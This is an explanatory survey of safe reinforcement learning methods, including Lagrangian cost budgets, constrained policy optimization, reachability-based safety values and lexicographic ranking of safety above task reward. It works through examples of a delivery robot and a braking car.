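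An adaptive multiplier makes training easier to tune because the designer sets a cost budget instead of a fixed penalty coefficient. The budget has the same units as the cost, while the right coefficient depends on the scale of the reward, the scale of the cost and how the two trade off, none of which the designer knows in advance. The adaptive method still needs a step size, but choosing it poorly only makes the solution worse, whereas a poor coefficient changes the problem being solved.

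Ramirez and colleagues support this with two experiments. In the first, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. With a fixed penalty, they needed seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target, two to bracket it and five to get closer. Earlier work had shown that a constrained method could do the same in one run.

In the second, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54% or below and the six largest gave 75% or more, so none hit the 70% target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the closest penalty. The paper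 acknowledges that a finer search between coefficients of 1 and 2.15 might have found one that worked, but the designer would have to know to search in that range.

Neither task involves reinforcement learning, where the agent has to estimate its cost from a limited number of noisy trajectories. Some evidence from reinforcement learning suggests the same, however. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and gave it a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ignored the zone and incurred a huge cost. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward.

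Ramirez and colleagues recommend a penalty instead of a constraint when a designer prefers less of something but has no threshold in mind. A constraint's budget may also be impossible to meet. If the delivery robot's budget were 15, even the slow route would exceed it, and λ would rise by 0.1 at every update without end. They regard this endless growth as a useful warning, since a fixed penalty would give no sign that anything was wrong.

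### Why the multiplier oscillates

The delivery robot's cycle is a simple example of the method's best-known weakness, the lag in the multiplier. The multiplier responds to costs the agent has already incurred, so it is still low when the policy first becomes dangerous and still high after it has become safe. A smaller step size doesn't remove the lag. With η = 0.002, the robot would exceed its budget for nine iterations in a row before λ passed 0.25.

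Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the Lagrangian being linear in λ for a fixed policy, which puts its minimum at one end of λ's permitted range. The minimising λ is zero if the cost is even slightly under budget and the largest permitted value if it is slightly over. Updating λ in small steps makes this switch more gradual, but the updates still push λ towards one extreme or the other.

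An established remedy is to update the multiplier with a PID controller, borrowed from engineering. The ordinary rule responds only to the accumulated cost above the limit. A PID rule also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising, but it has more settings to tune. Three methods from 2026 take different approaches.

Yu and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve that has a single lowest point, which a short numerical search finds after each batch of trajectories. Away from its limits, the multiplier satisfies

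λ = β(c + m − d).

Here c is the average cost, and m is a weighted average cost that gives more weight to trajectories that score well after the cost penalty. The constant β sets how strongly λ responds. If every trajectory has the same cost, m equals c. In that case, with β = 0.1 and a budget of 25, λ starts to rise when the cost passes 12.5 and reaches 2.5 when the cost reaches the budget, so the agent is penalised before it exceeds the limit.

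The experiments used simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost for moving too fast. For a four-legged robot, the share of training updates over budget fell from 38.7% with the ordinary multiplier to 6.7% with the new one. For a two-legged walker, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. Final rewards were about the same for the first robot and slightly higher for the second. Responding early explains only part of the gain. A simpler version that also began to respond at half the budget, but used a fixed reference point, was over budget in 24.8% of updates on the four-legged robot. The new multiplier also moved about 11 times as far per update as the ordinary one. "Damping" here refers to the cost, which became steadier because the multiplier reacted faster.

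Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the ordinary multiplier and add a temporary boost while the policy is over budget. The policy update uses an effective multiplier of

λ + αg/‖∇g‖²,

where g is the excess cost, ‖∇g‖ measures how sharply the cost changes as the policy's parameters change, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the excess is 10 and α is 0.3. If the cost changes slowly, with ‖∇g‖ = 2, the boost is 0.75. If it changes quickly, with ‖∇g‖ = 10, the boost is only 0.03, because a small step is enough to bring the policy back and a large one would overshoot. The boost vanishes once the policy is within budget, so it leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged.

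On four simulated navigation tasks, this method had the highest return of any that met the budget. Its results on five locomotion tasks were less consistent. On a simulated cheetah, it scored about 2,010, while a rival method scored 2,870 and also met the budget. The boost depends on a good estimate of ∇g, which is hard to get when costs are rare. It also reintroduces a coefficient, α, that has to be chosen. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, but they also offer a rule that sets α from the size of the violation.

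*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses what happens after the agent returns to safety, when the multiplier falls, reward dominates the policy update again, and the agent drifts back over the limit. It adds a second multiplier that doesn't fall. For each state in a training batch, the algorithm tries a few dozen random changes to the agent's action and looks for a small one that brings the predicted cost closer to the budget. If it finds one, it pulls the policy towards the changed action, and the second multiplier grows. When no correction is needed, this multiplier keeps its value, so the pull returns at full strength the next time one is. Unlike with a safety filter, the agent still carries out its own actions in the environment.

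On eight tasks with a budget of 25, an ordinary multiplier method ended over budget on four, with an average cost of 195 on the worst. The version with the second multiplier stayed within budget on all eight and never averaged more than 14.4. Its return more than doubled on the four-legged robot, from 1,331 to 2,886, and fell by about a tenth on two navigation tasks. Average costs this far below the limit suggest that the agent leaves much of its budget unused. This may be partly because a multiplier that can only grow cannot come back down if the cost critic has overestimated the danger.

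### Keeping every policy within the budget

Damping reduces violations during training but doesn't rule them out. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* calls this a major drawback of the Lagrangian method, which guarantees safety only once training has converged. A robot that learns on real hardware has to run the intermediate policies too, so their safety matters as much as that of the final policy.

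Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, uses data from the current policy to predict how a change would affect reward and cost. At each update, it chooses the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within budget and the new policy within a "trust region", where action probabilities stay close to the old ones. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that, at the current policy, the prediction of reward matches the true objective in both value and slope. The prediction becomes less reliable further away, so the steps have to be small.

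CPO recomputes the multiplier from scratch at each update, so it doesn't rely on an outdated value. If errors have pushed the policy over its cost limit and no permitted change would fix this, CPO leaves reward out of one update and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any one state. The guarantee is weak in practice. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400 times ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so with a budget of 25, the bound is higher than any possible total once ε passes about 0.054.

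CPO does better in simulation than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues found that it kept costs close to the limit throughout training, while a multiplier method often overshot or undershot. On the circle task, the multiplier method roughly met the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, after about 350 iterations. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations on simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. CPO did worse in later tests by Belouadah and colleagues, where it finished over the budget of 25 on several tasks, with a cost of 33.3 on one that involved steering a car.

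Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the total budget into limits for individual states. They start from a policy that already meets the budget and build a function L(s) that bounds the cost still to come. At the start, L can be no larger than the budget. In every state, including the start, a new policy must satisfy

cost now + expected L in the next state ≤ L in this state.

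If this condition holds in every state, the expected total cost of a trajectory is at most the value of L at the starting state, so the policy stays within the budget. An agent can check the condition one state at a time, without simulating whole trajectories.

The method spreads the unused part of the budget over the episode so that the policy can improve. Suppose the budget is 5, the starting policy has an expected cost of 2, and an episode lasts 60 steps on average. Each step gets an allowance of (5 − 2)/60, or 0.05. In each state, the new policy may choose actions whose expected future cost, as measured by L, is up to 0.05 higher than under the old policy. The improved policy becomes the new starting point, and the method recalculates the allowance.

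Chow and colleagues tested this on a grid of 625 squares, where a robot had to reach a goal while passing through few obstacles. Once their learning algorithms had found a safe policy, every later policy in training was safe too. The Lagrangian method often earned less and broke the limit more, even though the researchers had searched extensively for a good multiplier. The proof that Chow and colleagues' method finds the best policy applies only if the starting policy is already close to it. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) identifies a more basic limitation, which is that safety during training depends on having a safe policy to start from. An engineer can train one by minimising only the quantity that the constraint limits, but nothing keeps the agent safe during that training.

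### Budgets that allow rare disasters

A policy can meet its budget exactly and still be dangerous, because the budget applies to the average cost per trip. The delivery robot's best policy has a cost of 40 on a quarter of its trips. A policy that had zero cost on 999 trips and a cost of 25,000 on the thousandth would meet the same budget.

One response is to constrain the conditional value at risk instead, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of trips. For the policy with one disaster in a thousand trips, this average is 2,500, a hundred times the ordinary average. *TRC* (2023) applies a limit of this kind within a trust-region method like CPO. The designer still has to decide how much of the tail to include, and the agent has to estimate the average from events it rarely sees.

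A stricter approach requires the agent to stay within budget on every trajectory. An ordinary policy can't do this well because its state doesn't record how much of the budget it has used. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward so that exceeding the budget is never worthwhile. The remaining budget starts at d and falls as the agent incurs costs, so the agent can take risks while plenty is left and become cautious as the budget runs out. Because the budget is part of the starting state, training can vary it between episodes to produce one policy that works for many budgets.

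The fast route's cost always exceeds 25, so if the constraint must hold with certainty, the delivery robot can never take it, and its reward drops from 8.25 to 7. *Saute RL* describes this requirement as too restrictive for some applications, and its method doesn't address violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusts the starting budget as training proceeds to reduce those violations. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several related ideas, including one that requires the agent to respect its limit at every step. Researchers have proved that some problems with that requirement are computationally hard.

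The certainty also holds only for an agent that has learned the best policy for the altered problem. In the comparisons by Yu and colleagues, agents trained with the remaining budget in their state kept their average cost within a budget of 25 on all five locomotion tasks. Their average cost exceeded the budget in 11 of 18 harder settings, where the agents observed only first-person images.

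## Keeping the task inside the safe set of a separate safety value

A cost budget limits a total, so it can count one collision as less serious than many small lapses. Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least a metre from people, and its cost is the number of seconds it spends closer than that. On trip A, it hits one person but keeps well clear of everyone else. On trip B, it follows a slow walker at 90 centimetres for half a minute. The safety margin is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. Here it is the distance to the nearest person minus one metre.

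| | Worst safety margin | Total cost | Within a budget of 25? | Margin never negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A | −1.0 m | 1 | Yes | No |
| Trip B | −0.1 m | 30 | No | No |

The budget accepts the trip with the collision and rejects trip B, in which the robot touched nobody. A rule based on the worst margin rejects both trips but ranks trip B as the less serious failure. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) make the same argument about driving in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*: a car has to keep its distance at every moment, because a good average doesn't help if it crashes in a single time step.

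The third approach therefore trains a second value function based on the worst moment of a trajectory instead of a sum over it. The safety value V_S(s) is the smallest safety margin the agent meets if it starts in s and follows the policy that keeps this minimum as high as possible. If V_S(s) is zero or more, some policy avoids failure forever from s, so the safe set consists of the states where V_S(s) ≥ 0. Each policy π also has its own safety value, V_S^π(s), which can't be higher than V_S(s).

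A designer could instead keep the cost signal and set its budget to zero, which in theory selects the same states. But a cost value can't be negative, so safe states must have a value of exactly zero, which a network almost never outputs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, prefer the safety value because its sign changes at the boundary between safe and unsafe states. When they replaced it with a cost value in their method, the agent classed far too many states as unsafe, and its return fell on all eight tasks they tried. The average normalised return dropped from 0.39 to −0.03.

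### Computing the safety value of the braking car

The worst margin on a trajectory is either the present one or the worst of those still to come. The agent can't change the present margin, so it should choose the action that leads to the state with the highest safety value. With g(s) for the safety margin, this gives the recursion

V_S(s) = the smaller of g(s) and the highest V_S(s′) over all actions.

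The car approaching the wall shows how this finds the safe set. The margin is the car's distance d from the wall. We treat the wall as a line on the road, so a car that can't stop crosses it and its margin becomes negative. Time moves in one-second steps, and v is the car's speed in m/s at the start of a step. A car that brakes loses 5 m/s and travels v − 2.5 metres, while a car that coasts keeps its speed and travels v metres. If speeds are multiples of 5 m/s and distances are multiples of 2.5 metres, every move ends on a grid point.

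The calculation starts with V_S = g, which ignores the future, and then applies the recursion to all states at once in repeated sweeps. For example, the car 7.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s starts with an estimate of 7.5. Braking takes it to the wall at 5 m/s, where the estimate is 0, and coasting takes it 2.5 metres past the wall, where the estimate is −2.5. The first sweep uses the better of these, 0, so the state looks just safe. But the same sweep lowers the estimate for a car at the wall at 5 m/s to −2.5, so the second sweep lowers the original state's estimate to −2.5 as well. It stays there because the car will overshoot by at least 2.5 metres whatever it does.

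The table gives the shortest distance that the estimates mark as safe at each speed:

| Sweeps | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 3 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 22.5 m |
| True boundary, v²/10 | 2.5 m | 10 m | 22.5 m |

Each sweep adds a second of look-ahead, and the level set shrinks towards the true safe set from outside. If the calculation stops early, some states from which failure is unavoidable still count as safe. Once it has converged, V_S(d, v) equals d − v²/10, the function used earlier to describe the car's safe set.

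The safety value also distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones where the task values do not. At 10 metres and 10 m/s, coasting has a higher task value than braking (9.49 points against 9.33), but the safety value is −10 for coasting for a second and 0 for braking.

### Why learning needs a discount

The grid calculation worked because the estimates started at the margin and could only fall. A network starts with arbitrary outputs and makes errors in both directions, and the recursion can't correct an estimate that is too low. For example, a car at rest 5 metres from the wall stays in the same state, so the recursion reduces to V_S = min(5, V_S). The correct value is 5, but every lower number also satisfies this equation, so an estimate of −3 stays at −3.

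In mathematical terms, the recursion is not a contraction, which is an update that brings any two sets of estimates closer together by a fixed factor. The usual proofs that Q-learning converges need one. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved the problem with a discounted update:

V_S(s) ← (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·(the smaller of g(s) and the highest V_S(s′) over all actions).

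Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and only the present margin counts. For the car at rest with γ = 0.9, one update raises the estimate from −3 to 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.2, and each further update reduces its distance from 5 by 10%. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned safe sets against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, three times the practical limit of grid methods.

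Discounting also moves the boundary. On the car's grid, the discounted safety value at 10 m/s is d − 7.5γ − 2.5γ². This reaches zero at 8.8 metres when γ = 0.9 and at 9.9 metres when γ = 0.99. The true boundary is 10 metres, so a doomed car at 9 metres counts as safe when γ = 0.9. Engineers usually raise γ towards 1 during training to reduce this error, but doing so weakens the contraction.

Two papers from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a fixed policy using longer stretches of experience. Each training target takes the worst margin the robot met over a random number of steps, about 100 on average in the main setting, and includes the network's estimate for the remaining time only with some probability. That probability keeps the update a contraction, while the length of the stretch determines how accurate the result is, so a designer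 can improve accuracy without weakening the contraction. Longer stretches also speed up learning, because a one-step update carries information about a failure back only one step at a time. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method located the boundary and estimated the margin more accurately than the one-step update.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by its discount before taking the worst one. The zero level set stays exact because a positive factor can't change a margin's sign, and they prove that the matching update is a contraction. Their proofs concern reaching a target, but they note that the same arguments hold for avoiding failure. When the task is to avoid failure over an infinite horizon, though, margins in the distant future count for almost nothing,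 so every safe state has a value of exactly zero and the function no longer shows how much room the agent has. A cost value has the same practical weakness, because it also puts the whole safe set at one end of its range.

### Reward inside the safe set, recovery outside it

Yu and colleagues point out that the agent needs to take the safest action only at the edge of the safe set, and that further inside, it can pursue the task. An agent that only maximised its safety value would be of little use. The car would apply full braking 100 metres from the wall, because stopping there gives it the largest margin.

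Their method, Reachability Constrained RL, gives the agent a different objective in each region:

- From a starting state inside the safe set, the policy maximises its return V^π(s), subject to V_S^π(s) ≥ 0.
- From a starting state outside it, failure is certain, so the policy ignores reward and maximises V_S^π(s), which makes the worst violation as small as possible.

The designer can't program this split directly, because the safe set is unknown when training starts. Yu and colleagues instead train a network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each state. The policy maximises V^π(s) + λ(s)·V_S^π(s), averaged over starting states, and λ(s) grows wherever the policy's safety value V_S^π(s) is negative.

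The car example shows how this formula produces both regimes. At 30 metres and 10 m/s, the car can coast for another second and still stop in time, so the multiplier can stay at zero and the car can pursue reward. At 10 metres, coasting scores 9.49 − 10λ and braking scores 9.33, so any multiplier above 0.016 makes the car brake. At 8 metres, the best possible safety value is −2, so the constraint can't be met and the multiplier grows until it reaches a cap. By then, reward hardly affects the total, and the car brakes to limit the overshoot.

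A constrained Markov decision process has one multiplier for the whole task, so harm gets the same weight at 30 metres as at 8. With a multiplier for each state, harm can get less weight in some states and more in others. Yu and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to a local optimum. They also showed that if training starts from every part of the safe set, a policy that meets the constraint keeps the agent safe throughout that set. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists a result for this method with 112 state dimensions, most of them simulated laser scanner readings.

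### Recovery and chance

Some systems can continue after a violation. A drone that has dropped below its minimum altitude can climb again, and the objective outside the safe set should encourage it to do so. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) points out that the objective in Reachability Constrained RL may not. Suppose the drone is already a metre too low. Whether it climbs back at the next step or stays there forever, its worst margin is −1, so both choices have the same safety value. The safety value is also a weak training signal, because it doesn't change when the agent improves any part of the trajectory except the worst.

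Their method, RESPO, goes back to a discounted sum of costs outside the safe set. If the cost is the size of the violation and γ = 0.99, the sum is 1 for climbing back at once and 100 for staying low. Ganai and colleagues proved that, in systems without randomness and with γ close enough to 1, the best policy returns to the safe set whenever it can, at the lowest possible cost. But the sum brings back the problem from the start of this section. The delivery robot's total violation is 1 on trip A and 3 on trip B, or slightly less with discounting, so an agent that minimised this sum would choose trip A, the one with the collision. Which objective is better depends on whether a deep violation does more damage than a long one, and the designer can give depth more weight by making the cost rise more steeply with it.

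RESPO also accounts for randomness, whereas Reachability Constrained RL assumes that an action always has the same result. When results are random, an average safety value can be badly misleading. If the worst margin is 5 metres on 99% of trajectories and −1 metre on the rest, the average is 4.94 metres, which looks very safe. Requiring that no trajectory fail would be too strict, because few states in a noisy system would pass.

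RESPO therefore learns φ(s), the probability that the agent will ever enter the failure set from s. Its recursion is simple:

φ(s) = 1 if s is in the failure set; otherwise φ(s) = the expected φ(s′).

This works because each trajectory counts as either 0 or 1, and the average of such numbers is a probability. In the example above φ is 0.01. The method calculates φ for the safest available policy and uses it to weight the two objectives:

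(1 − φ(s))·V(s) − φ(s)·V_C(s).

If even the safest policy fails 10% of the time from some state, return gets 90% of the weight there and cost gets 10%. In a system without randomness, φ is always 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to the two separate regimes. Inside the safe set, RESPO requires the expected cost to be exactly zero, which is the condition Zheng and colleagues found hard to learn. However, RESPO uses φ, not the cost value, to decide which objective applies.

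### Learning the safe set from recorded data

Learning a safety value by trial and error requires failures, which may be unacceptable on real equipment. Zheng and colleagues instead train on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, some safe and some not. Their method, FISOR, has three stages, none of which depends on another's unfinished results. In Reachability Constrained RL, by contrast, the policy, its two value functions and the multiplier all change together.

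The first stage learns the safety value. The update needs the best next action, but a network can badly overrate actions that never appear in the data, and the agent can't try them to check. FISOR therefore compares only recorded actions, using asymmetric regression. At the setting of 0.9 that Zheng and colleagues use, actions safer than the current estimate get nine times the weight of more dangerous ones. Suppose the data contain two equally common actions in some state, with safety values of 4 and −6. Ordinary regression would estimate −1 and class the state as unsafe. Asymmetric regression gives 3, close to the value of the safer action. The estimate still leaves out safe actions that are missing from the data, so the learned safe set depends on how much the data cover.

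The second stage learns the reward values in a similar way. In the third, a policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, weighting some more heavily than others. In a state with a safety value of zero or more, actions that would leave the safe set get zero weight, and the others get more weight the better they are for the task. In all other states, an action's weight depends only on how much it improves safety. To act, the trained policy generates 16 candidate actions and carries out the safest.

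The separation makes training more stable, but the second stage doesn't account for safety, so its reward values may include reward from a shortcut that the policy isn't allowed to take. An agent could then choose a safe action because it leads towards the shortcut, but be blocked from taking the shortcut when it gets there.

Zheng and colleagues tested the recovery objective by removing it, so that the policy learned nothing from states outside the safe set. The full method kept the cost below the limit on all six simulated navigation tasks, while the version without the recovery objective exceeded the limit on five. Even an agent that starts in a safe state evidently leaves the safe set often enough that it needs to learn how to return.

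In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also learn a safety value from recordings, in this case of real cars driven at the limits of their grip. Their margin combines the distance to obstacles with the car's stability, because a swerve that misses an obstacle can still end in a spin. They turn the safety value into a cost and train the driving policy under an ordinary budget with a PID-controlled multiplier. This cost can rise before a collision or spin, but the limit again applies to an expected total. In simulation and on a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the policy reached its goal more often and kept larger margins than the comparison methods.

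### Policies that can pass on either side

The safe actions in a state may form separate groups. For example, a drone heading for a pillar can pass on the left or the right but not go straight ahead. Most of these methods use a policy that samples actions from a bell curve with a single mean. If the curve covers both routes, it also gives a high probability to flying straight into the pillar.

FISOR avoids this with a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps, so that different starting points can end on different sides of the pillar. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train a policy of this kind while the agent interacts with its environment. For each unfinished action, the learned values determine the direction in which to change it:

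- If the state and the action both have safety values of zero or more, the change should increase the expected reward.
- If the state's safety value is negative, the change should increase the safety value of the action.

The network learns to produce these directions, and following them step by step turns a random action into a suitable one. An earlier technique did this for reward alone. Unlike in FISOR, the reward values are those of the policy being trained, so they reflect which actions the safety rule excludes.

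To estimate a state's safety value, the method compares several slightly altered versions of the action the policy chose and picks the safest. Comparing more versions made the method more cautious. On a simulated quadrotor task, raising the number from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but left the drone further from its target.

Li and colleagues also compared the three methods on two simulated robots with a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps per episode above the limit, averaged over five training runs:

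| Method | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability Constrained RL | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

RESPO had ten times as much training as the other two. The high cost of Reachability Constrained RL on the cheetah comes mainly from two of the five runs, which broke the limit at almost every step. Reachability Constrained RL's objective forbids any violation, but that only helps if training finds a policy that satisfies it. Safe Score Matching also depends on a learned safety value, and it assumes a system without randomness. When a quadrotor had to follow a circle close to its altitude limits, Safe Score Matching tracked the circle best but marked the fewest states as safe, and RESPO predicted safety correctly more often.

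### Combining the safety value with the task

All these methods keep two value functions and need a rule for choosing between them. Another line of work builds the goal into the recursion. Learning separately to reach a goal and to avoid failure isn't enough, because a drone whose only route to its target crosses a no-fly zone can reach the target or stay safe, but not both. Hsu and colleagues therefore learn a single value for reaching a target without failing on the way. Their discounted version is always conservative, which the update for safety alone doesn't guarantee.

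*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that five standard problems of this type are special cases of one general problem. In it, the system must either reach a target before a deadline or be in a given region when the deadline arrives, and must respect its constraints until then. Avoiding failure is the case with no target, where only the smallest margin matters. The result is mathematical and covers goals that an agent either achieves or misses, not rewards that accumulate.

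Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to ordinary rewards. They learn a joint value, Q_J, in which the safety value acts as a ceiling on the task's return. Leaving out the worst-case disturbances that they also include, the update is

Q_J(s, a) ← (1 − γ)·min{r, g(s)} + γ·min{r + the expected highest Q_J in s′, Q_S(s, a)},

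where Q_S(s, a) is the safety value of taking action a and then following the policy that Q_J produces. With γ close to 1, the second term dominates. For the car at the edge of its safe set, the ceiling is −10 for coasting and 0 for braking, so the 9.49 points for coasting no longer matter and the car brakes. There is no multiplier to adjust.

The ceiling caps a return measured in points with a margin measured in metres, however, so the scale of the margin matters. At 30 metres and 10 m/s, the car can earn 25.7 points by driving to the wall, but its safety value is 20. The ceiling therefore applies even though the car has plenty of room, and the agent tries to increase its margin instead of its return. Multiplying the margin by ten raises the ceiling to 200 without moving the boundary of the safe set. Rao and colleagues include a scaling of this kind, so the designer again has something to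 tune. A poor choice makes the agent too cautious or too slow to learn, but it doesn't change which states count as safe.

The two values also depend on each other, because Q_S describes a policy that changes whenever Q_J does. Rao and colleagues therefore update Q_S faster than Q_J, so that it stays nearly correct for the current policy. They prove convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions, and show that the resulting policy stays in the safe set. The proof doesn't apply to their experiments with neural networks on continuous control tasks, but the trained agents still had almost no violations, even when an adversary disturbed them.

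## Ranking safety above the task

A designer who sets a cost budget has to choose one that the agent can meet, and may not know what that is. The delivery robot, for example, could not meet a budget of 15, because the slow route has a cost of 20 and the fast route 40. The fourth approach requires only an order of priority. The robot keeps the options that are best for safety and uses reward to choose among them, so it takes the slow route. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend ranking when a designer wants the safest possible agent but doesn't know how safe it can be.

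Ranking safety above the task lowers the robot's reward when the budget is large. With a budget of 25, the best constrained policy mixes the two routes and earns 8.25 points. The robot that ranks safety first earns 7 and leaves a fifth of the budget unused.

### Why an ordering is not a very large weight

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from the theory of rational choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, we can represent those preferences by giving each outcome a single number, its utility. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner dropped this axiom in 1954. Each utility then becomes a list of numbers, and the lists are compared in lexicographic order, like words in a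 dictionary, so the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal.

Shakerinava and colleagues add one outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, so representing them takes two numbers instead of one: the probability of staying safe, and the expected reward, which matters only when two gambles are equally safe.

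This is consistent with the earlier result that a finite penalty can be enough, because that result concerned one deterministic system at a time, where a policy either fails or doesn't. When failure is random, a penalty p lowers the expected return by only p times the probability of failure, so a large enough reward can always outweigh a small enough risk. Shakerinava and colleagues want a reward that works in any environment, and they accept that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

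They also prove that, with finitely many states and discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Constrained problems guarantee neither property, which is why the delivery robot had to choose between routes at random.

The strictness of this ranking is also the main objection to it. If one route has a 0.0010% chance of a collision and another has 0.0011%, the robot must take the first, even if that route takes all day. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice. Practical algorithms therefore treat actions as equally safe when their risks are nearly equal.

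### The actions left to the task

Let Q₁(s, a) be the safety score of an action, usually minus the expected discounted cost. For a tolerance ε, the task may choose from

A(s) = all actions a with Q₁(s, a) ≥ (the highest Q₁ in s) − ε.

This is a level set over actions with a threshold that depends on the state, and at least one action always meets it. The worst-case safety value in the previous section had a fixed threshold of zero, which no action can meet once failure is unavoidable.

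The car shows what the moving threshold does. Suppose a crash costs 1, discounted by 10% per second, and the car chooses once a second whether to brake or coast. With ε = 0.05:

| State at 10 m/s | Q₁ of braking | Q₁ of coasting | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m from the wall | 0 | 0 | Both |
| 10 m | 0 | −0.90 | Braking |
| 8 m | −0.89 | −0.92 | Both |

The first two rows show the behavior a designer wants. In the third, the crash is unavoidable and braking only delays it by 0.3 seconds, so the safety scores for braking and coasting differ by less than ε. The choice then depends on reward, and the car coasts into the wall at 10 m/s, although braking would have reduced the impact speed to 4.5 m/s. A cost that rises with impact speed would prevent this, as would lowering the tolerance ε to 0.01.

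### Lexicographic Q-learning

The algorithm of Skalse and colleagues keeps a separate Q-function for each objective, in order of priority. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It drops every action whose Q₁ is more than ε below the best.
2. From the remaining actions, it drops those whose Q₂ is more than ε below the best that remains, and so on down the list.
3. It picks at random from what is left, apart from an occasional exploratory action.
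4. It moves each Qᵢ(s, a) towards the reward for objective i plus γ times the highest Qᵢ in the next state, counting only actions that the higher objectives allow there.

The last step matters most because ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, so the task's values would include reward from forbidden shortcuts, as FISOR's do. With the maximum restricted to allowed actions, a state's value includes only the reward the agent can get from it by taking those actions.

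Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are bounded.
- Either the agent discounts the future or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- Learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above zero but below the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in a state.

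The fourth condition requires the agent to keep trying dangerous actions during training, and Skalse and colleagues say they don't guarantee safety while learning. The fifth is hard to check because nobody knows the true values in advance. Taken literally, it also excludes exact ties in safety, because a tie makes the smallest difference zero. But the agent can use the task to choose only among actions that tie on safety, so the condition makes sense only for nonzero differences. The tolerance has to be positive because two equally safe actions will rarely have equal estimates, and without it the agent would discard one of them by accident.

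The same paper has a version that trains a policy directly. It maximises the task's return while using a multiplier to keep the safety score within a tolerance of the best level found so far. In effect, this is the constrained method with a budget found during training.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks. When a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe region, the ranked agents all learned fairly safe policies, and the Q-learning version earned about as much reward as an agent that ignored safety. On a large grid with unsafe squares, the Q-learning version was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-based versions were about as safe there as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward. At a busy road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as a random driver, though rewards still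 rose. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. This is a doubtful benefit when the first objective is safety, because the car learned to reach its destination without learning to avoid other cars.

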